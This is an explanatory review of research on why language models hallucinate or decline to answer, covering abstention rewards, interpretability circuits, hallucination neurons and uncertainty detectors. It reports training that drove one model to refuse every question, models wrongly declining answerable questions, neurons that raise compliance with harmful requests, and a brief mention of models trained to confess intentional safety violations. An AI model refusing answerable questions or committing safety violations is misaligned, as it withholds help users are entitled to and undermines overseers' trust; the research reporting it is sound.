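Reasoning training doesn't have to weaken abstention. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, caught all of Yang and Wang's impossible problems. Most of this evidence concerns questions with missing information, and a model can often detect the gap by reading carefully. A model may find it harder to detect that a birthday is missing from its own parameters.

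### What happens when training rewards declining

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when training uses the penalty from the scoring argument to discourage guessing. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the type of training the paper uses, a model gives a group of answers to the same question. Training then makes an answer more likely if it earns more than the group's average and less likely if it earns less.

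Suppose a group of eight replies contains six wrong answers and two of "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so declining scores above average and becomes more likely. The group has no right answer that could score higher. Early in training, groups like this outnumber the others that could teach the model when to abstain, so it learns to decline before it learns to recall more facts. In one run, the model ended up declining every question. All its replies then earned the same reward, so none differed from the average and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

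A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else has the opposite effect. In the group above, every reply earns zero, so the model doesn't change. In a group with a right answer, declining to answer earns less than average and becomes less likely, so the model soon stops declining at all.

KARL makes the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer the question, as estimated throughout training from a group of the model's own answers. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and declining both earn −1. If none is right, declining earns 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

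Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the simple right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to recall as much as it can. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's reward, and the model learns to decline questions that it still consistently gets wrong.

Gao and colleagues tested two small open models on real search queries, without letting them look anything up. The last column below shows the score after subtracting one point per wrong answer, calculated from the published percentages.

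| Model | Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right or wrong (1, 0) | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed penalty (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None, only a prompt | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
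| Qwen2.5 7B | Right or wrong (1, 0) | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed penalty (1, 0, −1) | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL cut Llama's wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points and raised its right answers by 4.0 points. But KARL's caution still led to fewer right answers than right-or-wrong training, 42.7% compared with 56.3%.

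Both stages were necessary. Without the second, Llama answered 50.6% of questions correctly but 31.4% incorrectly. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, Llama completely stopped declining to answer. The second stage couldn't restore this behavior because it can't reward a reply that the model no longer produces.

Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using their own reliability score. If each wrong answer loses points, the ranking depends on how many. For Llama, KARL is the best of the four options in the table when a wrong answer loses between about 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the fixed penalty is best above that. For Qwen, the fixed penalty is already best at 0.8 points, even though it leaves 83% of the questions unanswered.

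KARL's reward can favor guessing even when the model is probably wrong. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question, and seven of them are attempts with the same chance of being right. If the eighth reply declines to answer, it earns 1 only if all seven attempts are wrong. On average, guessing instead earns more once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed penalty. This helps explain why models trained with KARL answer more questions and also make more mistakes.

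### How much do incentives explain?

These experiments strongly support one part of the incentive argument. Right-or-wrong rewards eliminated abstention in both of Gao and colleagues' models, and different rewards restored it. The effect also carried over to subjects outside the training. On biomedical questions, KARL reduced Llama's wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.5%, while its right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%.

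The evidence that public leaderboards cause released models to guess is weaker. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but they don't link any developer's decisions to those tests. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on plain accuracy, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon although it often declines to answer. Developers can evidently accept a lower accuracy score when they want a more cautious model.

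Better incentives also don't give a model a way to identify its wrong answers. Compared with right-or-wrong training, KARL reduced Llama's wrong answers by 27 points, but it also reduced right answers by nearly 14 points. A model that could identify its errors perfectly would have lost no right answers. Some of the loss may come from how KARL trains recall, but some probably reflects the difficulty of separating right answers from wrong ones, which Yona and colleagues consider the central problem. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. But a model that can't separate its answers well would have to decline a great many questions to get there.

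Long answers are another difficulty. KARL treats each reply as right, wrong or declined, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge doesn't suit open-ended writing. If a model knows only twenty of the thirty claims in a biography, refusing to write it would withhold those twenty, so training needs to reward the model for leaving out or qualifying the other ten.

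## What happens inside a model when it guesses instead of declining?

Post-training can teach a model to decline the right questions only if the model's internal activity differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers look for this difference by measuring and altering that activity rather than by asking the model, because a model's description of its own reasoning can be false.

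In most current language models, every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for that token. Parts called attention heads move information between tokens, for example from a name to the end of a question. Networks of artificial neurons then process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second program to break the activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or a first name.

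A feature may be active before a wrong answer without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes. They call this a causal intervention.

### A familiar name suppresses declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name it had no facts about, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they rephrased the prompt as a user's question, the reply was an apology for not being able to find a record of a sports figure with that name.

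In the second case, features related to sport pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features are on by default because features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them. The unfamiliar name activated them further. Anthropic's summary for general readers calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default.

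The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes began its reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

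They then looked at a hallucination that they hadn't induced. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were suppressing the "can't answer" features. Weakening the "known answer" features enough made Haiku decline, and strengthening them in the Batson question made it hallucinate.

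Haiku apparently guessed because it recognised Karpathy's name, although it couldn't recall a paper of his. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can register that something exists without knowing any usable facts about it. Recognition may not require much knowledge of the name, since a classifier in that study could tell real names from invented ones by spelling alone, with an AUROC of 0.786.

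Strengthening Haiku's "unknown name" features did not make it decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to push features well beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

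### Can a feature steer a model that doesn't rely on it?

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

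They then asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered its parameters so that no part of the model could produce this feature, it declined far less often than usual.

The second result is better evidence that the model relies on the feature. To strengthen the feature, Ferrando and colleagues added a signal about twice as large as all the model's ordinary activity at that point, which might make the model decline through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) distinguishes steering a model with a feature from showing that the model uses it, using the same two Gemma features as a test case.

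The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced these heads' attention even to a known name. An unfamiliar name therefore seems to make the model retrieve less and be more likely to decline.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features affected whether the chat version declined. Pretraining seems to produce the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to connect it to declining. This would explain why Haiku guessed when continuing a sentence about Batkin but declined when answering a user.

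### The margin between answering and declining

Recognising a name is only one influence on whether a model declines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision as a whole in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer definitively. In SQuAD 2.0, the model has to answer from a passage that may not contain the answer. In MuSiQue, it has to combine several documents, one of which may be missing.

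Before it writes anything, a model gives every token a score, which it then converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They counted every other token as the start of an answer and defined

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of a declining token

A positive margin means the model is more likely to start answering than declining. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made its top answering token about 26 times as likely as its top declining token (e^3.25). The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or declined in their full replies 97.6% of the time.

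The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models were set to answer them.

The detailed results show that the models were also set to decline an average of 29% of the answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B was the most cautious, with a positive margin on only 11% of the unanswerable questions, but it had a negative margin on 45% of the answerable ones. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 41% and 25%. The models wrongly declined about as often as they wrongly answered, so an excessive tendency to answer can't fully explain these errors.

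### Early commitment and late correction

The margin is the sum of contributions from all the attention heads and neuron layers, plus a small remainder. To find the components that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues gave each promising one a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates toward 1 and, separately, toward 0. The components whose gates resisted one of these pushes make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components, with a range of 2.0% to 11.8% across models.

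The first 80% of the layers pushed the model towards answering, whether it eventually answered or declined. When it correctly declined, the later layers sharply reduced the margin in favour of answering. When it wrongly answered an unanswerable question, that margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to make the model decline. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models commit to answering early and that the later correction is often too weak.

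They tested this by amplifying components. Moderate amplification, up to three times the normal strength, had the expected effects:

| Components amplified | Wrongly answered, of unanswerable questions | Wrongly declined, of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Answering components | 42% | 21% |
| Declining components | 20% | 42% |

Amplifying the answering components 100 times or more almost eliminated wrong declines. Amplifying the declining components to even 1,000 times their normal strength still left the models answering about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the declining components are inherently too weak to guarantee abstention.

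The moderate tests are more convincing because amplifying a component 1,000 times probably disrupts the rest of the computation. A disrupted model would usually count as answering, since every token counts as answering except the 17 that count as declining.

The effects of removing components are also hard to reconcile with the components' names. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answering components, 32% of all decisions changed from declining to answering, and only 3% changed the other way. They explain that these components help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so without them it answers both.

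That explanation is plausible, but it means "answering component" is a misleading label. The gates classify a component by how its contribution differs between the two kinds of question, regardless of whether it favours answering or declining overall. In the paper's example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as a declining component, although it favours answering in both cases.

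Removing the declining components changed 17% of decisions from declining to answering and 8% the reverse, as expected if these components promote declining. But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini account for the entire difference. In the other eight models, the average was about 9% in each direction. The circuit clearly affects whether models answer, but the evidence that it consists of two opposing groups is much weaker.

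### A better decision from the same activity

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether a model should answer, based on the contributions of the circuit's components. On questions not used in training, it was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own margin. A similar network that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit was right 69.4% of the time, almost the same as the margin. The circuit therefore contains information that the model's decision doesn't fully use.

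Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions. The share of these that the model wrongly declined fell from 32% to 13%, while the published accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions it wrongly answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. The comparison favours the new policy somewhat, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned its cut-off but kept the margin's cut-off at zero. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, rose from 0.782 to 0.864.

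The policy also worked on two benchmarks that it hadn't been trained on, where its decisions were on average 6.9 points more accurate than the margin's. It improved on the margin for every model, including two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

Other research looks for individual neurons that are active when a model gives a false answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the KARL team) asked models trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly, never declining. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the false answers from neuron activity, penalising it for using many neurons. The classifier needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, and they call this small set H-neurons.

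For Mistral 7B, this classifier judged 78% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 62% for one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. It was right 91% of the time on a test with invented names, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right only 43% of the time on invented names, which is worse than a coin toss.

Gao and colleagues then scaled the activity of these neurons between zero and three times its normal level. More activity generally made models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", which means satisfying a request even when the response is untrue or unsafe, and that guessing is one form of this.

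This is a plausible connection, but the four tests measure compliance with bad premises, texts, objections and instructions, not whether suppressing the neurons makes a model decline a question about a fact it never learned. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when H-neurons were suppressed in Gemma 3 4B, the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Explicit refusals were marked as incorrect, so this result doesn't show whether the model had replaced some of its false answers with abstentions.

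Cavus and colleagues confirmed that H-neurons can predict false answers, but found that they aren't unique. Of the 22 neurons they identified in Gemma 3 4B across three sets of questions, 19 had activity that closely tracked that of other neurons. Because the classifier is penalized for using many neurons, it picks one member of such a group more or less arbitrarily, so another set might have worked as well.

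Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects and tested each one on the others. The mean AUROC was 0.783 within a subject but only 0.563 across subjects, not far above chance. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. However, their subjects included moral judgements, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code, where a wrong label isn't a false statement of fact in the usual sense. Gao and colleagues' classifiers did transfer from general trivia to biomedical questions. The evidence against a signal shared by all kinds of error is therefore stronger than the evidence against one shared by factual errors.

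The classifiers also worked on the base models, before post-training. Like Ferrando and colleagues' results, this suggests that pretraining produces much of the internal activity that distinguishes false answers from true ones.

### Is guessing a failure of control?

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. In their view, a model has information that a question is unanswerable but fails to act on it. This explanation is appealing because it suggests that developers could reduce hallucination without teaching models more facts.

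The argument relies on a weak standard for having information. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, the model's activity must contain some information about answerability. But that could be true on average even if many unanswerable questions produce activity similar to that for answerable ones. At the cut-off they chose, even the trained policy wrongly answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. In those cases, the model may have had no clear signal that the question was unanswerable.

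The Karpathy example also fits the explanation poorly. Haiku's "known answer" features were active when it didn't know the answer, so the signal was wrong, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe a correct signal that is too weak. The defaults also differ. Haiku's "can't answer" features are on until something suppresses them, while the ten smaller models lean towards answering until late in the computation. The difference might come from the models, the questions or the methods.

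The questions matter especially because noticing that nobody could answer a question is different from noticing that one's own answer is wrong. A model can learn that questions about the future or unsolved problems usually call for caution, but a question about an obscure person's birthday reads the same whether or not the model has learned the date. KUQ tests the limits of human knowledge, and the other two benchmarks in the main experiment supply the text the model should use. Nguyen and colleagues say their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out a similar gap in AbstentionBench, which doesn't distinguish questions that have no answer from those that are too hard for the model.

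The label "unanswerable" can be doubtful. One question in the KUQ benchmark asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said that data sharing and patient engagement could. The benchmark counts this as a failure to abstain, but many doctors would probably give the same answer.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about wrong answers. It distinguishes errors that draw on something the model learned about a subject from errors that don't. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a strong association between Obama and the city, while one that says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has little to draw on. To classify errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to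 the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

In Llama 3 8B, internal activity during association-based errors was much like that during correct recall. The best detector separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the other errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions that had produced errors without a strong association, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on questions that had produced association-based errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

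The control explanation is therefore most plausible for guesses about unfamiliar subjects. These guesses made up 84% of the model's errors in this experiment, and the model's activity contained a signal that training could use. But the training also made the model decline nearly 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. For association-based errors, such as Obama's birthplace, there is much less evidence of a warning that the model failed to act on. These errors are failures of knowledge, because the model has learned a misleading association.

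Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they give limited evidence about today's leading systems. Nguyen and colleagues also measured their margin only just before the first token of a reply. In a model that reasons at length, the choice between guessing and declining may come much later.

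## Can a false answer be detected from the model's own uncertainty?

Readers can't reliably spot a false answer from its tone. In a 2026 study, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar also found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

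A developer could display a confidence score next to each answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) tested this with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence indicators changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. In interviews and a survey, people also disagreed about what an AI system's "confidence" meant.

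Researchers have tried to score a model's uncertainty using the disagreement between its repeated answers, its own assessment of an answer, and its internal activity.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, a method developed by Farquhar and colleagues, relies on the idea that a model that hasn't learned a fact will often give a different answer when asked again. It measures how much the answers vary in meaning, because comparing the exact words would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

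The model first answers the question ten times with ordinary randomness and once with almost none. The researchers check the single low-randomness answer for accuracy.

A language model then sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The test runs in both directions because "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets KRAS", but not the reverse. The model compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this step because its judgements agreed well with people's.

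Finally, a program computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of group i. The standard version estimates it from the token probabilities of the answers. A "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group, so it also works on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

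Suppose a model gives these ten invented answers when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib:

| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (correct) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR, a different protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 (ln 10) if each had a different meaning. Entropy computed over exact wording would be 2.30 if no two answers were worded identically, even if all ten named KRAS G12C.

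The score of 0.90 applies to the question, so right and wrong answers all receive it. A system that declined every question scoring above 0.5 would withhold KRAS G12C, even though it was the most common answer. If the model had answered KRAS G12D all ten times, the score would be zero and the system would present the error as reliable.

The method can also group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

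### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Some of the questions normally come with a passage containing the answer, but they left the passages out.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning. The AUROC for semantic entropy hardly varied with the type or size of the model.

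The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors, which semantic entropy isn't designed to find. Semantic entropy still performed better than methods that could in principle find those errors too, and Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that arbitrary errors are a major part of models' errors. That inference depends on how well the other methods detect consistent errors. A method that detects them poorly would perform worse than semantic entropy even if they were common.

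Longer answers are harder to compare, because a model asked twice for the same biography may write about family the first time and career the second. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy of the answers across the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it takes much more computation, since a biography with ten claims and two questions per claim would need 60 extra answers.

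### Using one answer instead of ten

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, measure uncertainty at each token as the model writes a single answer, so they don't need extra answers. Their score combines the average uncertainty with the highest. The highest value matters because uncertainty may be low at every token in "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" except the last, and an average would dilute that one high value.

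On eight sets of questions and ten models, any difference in performance between this score and methods that need several answers was too small for the experiment to detect. The method needs access to the scores that the model gives to possible tokens, which some commercial services don't provide.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty from a model's raw token scores instead of its probabilities. Converting the scores to probabilities keeps only the differences between them, so raw scores of 12 and 10 produce the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 3, although the higher scores may reflect stronger evidence from training. The method still requires generating several answers and grouping them by meaning. Ma and colleagues report significantly better detection, including in cases where semantic entropy fails.

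### Asking the model whether it is right

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. Another is to show it an answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability it gives to "true" as the score. This probability is more finely graded than a stated percentage. If a model states 90% confidence in most of its answers, most comparisons between right and wrong answers will be ties.

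Farquhar and colleagues tested a demanding version of the true-or-false method. They showed the model its own ten sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples, then asked whether its main answer was true. The average AUROC was 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy. The method seemed to improve with model size, so semantic entropy may have less of an advantage in more capable models.

Later studies also found that self-assessment and other confidence scores distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones only moderately well. Yona and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4's discrimination score was at most 0.79 on medical questions, and another in which GPT-4o mini scored 0.68–0.72 on claims in biographies. They also cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, even though they sometimes hallucinate more.

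### Probes that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in that activity, h, by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on answers already marked as right or wrong. The small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the commit-abstain circuit is similar, but predicts whether a question is answerable.

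*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers, and the detectors that needed repeated answers all used the same five samples. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight sets of questions. "Token probability" is a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
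|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| True-or-false question | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Token probability | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best method using internal activity | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in 2024. This test used half as many samples as the original and included multiple-choice questions and questions that came with a passage, so it wasn't a repeat. But it shows that an AUROC from one experiment is a poor guide to performance in another. Token probability beat semantic entropy for all four models and needs only one answer, which supports Villani and colleagues' view that repeated sampling is often unnecessary.

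The last row somewhat overstates how well the methods work, because it gives the best of eight methods for each model, chosen after seeing the results. No single method was best for all four models. The trained methods also learned from questions in the same datasets that Li and colleagues used to test them.

### Flagging invented names in long answers

Probes are especially useful for long answers, because they can score each token as the model writes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, references and similar details. They had models write long, detailed answers about science, famous people, legal cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information.

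The probes read the model's activity near its last layer. Each detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

For Llama 3.3 70B, this simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90, and semantic entropy adapted to long answers reached 0.71. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more flexible probes outperform simple ones at this task.

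Claude's labels in Obeso and colleagues' study contain errors. A person who checked 50 details agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test, Claude found 81% of planted mistakes but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Details with insufficient information also counted as hallucinations, so a probe could have been scored as correct for flagging a true but obscure name.

A high AUROC is also easier to achieve on long answers than on a set of hard questions. A long answer about a court case will mention well-known places and institutions as well as obscure witnesses and dates. A detector that only distinguished famous details from obscure ones would separate many right details from wrong ones, but it would not show whether the model had learned a particular obscure date.

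Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text that another model wrote. This is useful in practice, but the probe can't be measuring the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. It must be responding at least partly to the text itself, for example to how plausible or unusual a name is.

### What imperfect discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They argue that at these levels, a developer can eliminate most errors only by withholding many right answers.

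Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right, to show how many right answers a model loses when it discards low-confidence answers to reduce errors. Right answers tend to have higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlap a great deal, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%, the simulated model has to discard 52% of its right answers. Poor calibration can't explain this result, because the scores were adjusted to be almost perfectly calibrated. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model loses about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only once the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

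The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Before the cut, the simulated model would answer 750 out of 1,000 questions correctly and 250 incorrectly. After the cut, it would give about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers a user received would still be false. To lower that share to 5% with the same simulated scores, the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers.

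AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers are lost when a detector removes errors, because it doesn't show which errors the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches every arbitrary error, but 30% of the model's errors are so consistent that they look exactly like right answers. Its AUROC is 0.85. If 250 of 1,000 answers are errors, it can remove 175 of them without losing a right answer, which leaves errors in 7.5% of the original 1,000. To reach 5%, it must remove 25 of the consistent errors, and it will lose about 250 of the 750 right answers in the process. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of errors against right answers retained, which would show where these losses begin.

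### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. Its token probabilities may also be high, and it may call the answer true when asked. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found such errors, in which the model's internal confidence was as high as its wording suggested.

Some of these errors are misconceptions from the training text. Others come from misleading associations, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago. Cheang and colleagues found that errors caused by such associations were much harder to detect than other errors.

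When a model gives the same false answer every time, a developer can't detect the error from the model's own uncertainty, even by taking more samples. The developer would have to correct what the model has learned or check its answers against an outside source.

### Do probes and confessions carry over to new cases?

A probe could find such errors if models represented truth separately from confidence. Yona and colleagues discuss this possibility as a strong objection to their view, because the information would already be inside the model and researchers would only need better ways to extract it. But they doubt that any single representation of truth covers all rare facts, partly because probes often perform poorly on data unlike their training data.

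In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported a probe with an average AUROC of 0.687, which did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers likewise did little better than chance on new subjects.

Obeso and colleagues found more encouraging results. Their probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions and detected wrong answers in mathematics, but probes trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones. They had expanded an existing collection of prompts roughly tenfold to cover more subjects and types of question, so some of the earlier failures may have come from narrow training data. This weakens the case that poor transfer reflects a basic limit, although it doesn't show that one probe can work for every kind of fact.

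Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which OpenAI trained models to confess to misconduct. The models learned to report intentional safety violations, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't be trained to report an error it doesn't represent internally.

This explanation is plausible because a model that has broken a rule usually has both the rule and its own actions in its context, while a model that has invented a birthday has no such record to consult. But even if training on one task doesn't carry over to the other, the information may still be there. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model directly on questions that had produced errors without a strong association, it learned to decline most new questions of that kind. The model evidently had some information about those errors, though training on a different task might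 not have led it to use that information.

### Does the limit hold for newer systems?

Most detectors published since 2025 fall within the range that Yona and colleagues describe. The best methods in Li and colleagues' comparison scored 0.78–0.82 on questions. They scored up to 0.93 at detecting faulty calls to software tools, but those errors have less to do with missing knowledge. Obeso and colleagues' score of 0.90 is above the range, but it comes from the easier mix of details in long answers. None of these scores reaches 0.95, the level at which the simulated drawback becomes small.

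Detecting false answers can still remove far fewer right answers than it does in the simulation. Kalai and colleagues' technique of asking a question twice, and declining to answer if the answers conflict, works as a simple detector. With GPT-5 on SimpleQA, it reduced wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. It therefore removed about two-thirds of the errors and one-seventh of the right answers. In the simulation, removing the same share of errors would also remove about 38% of the right answers.

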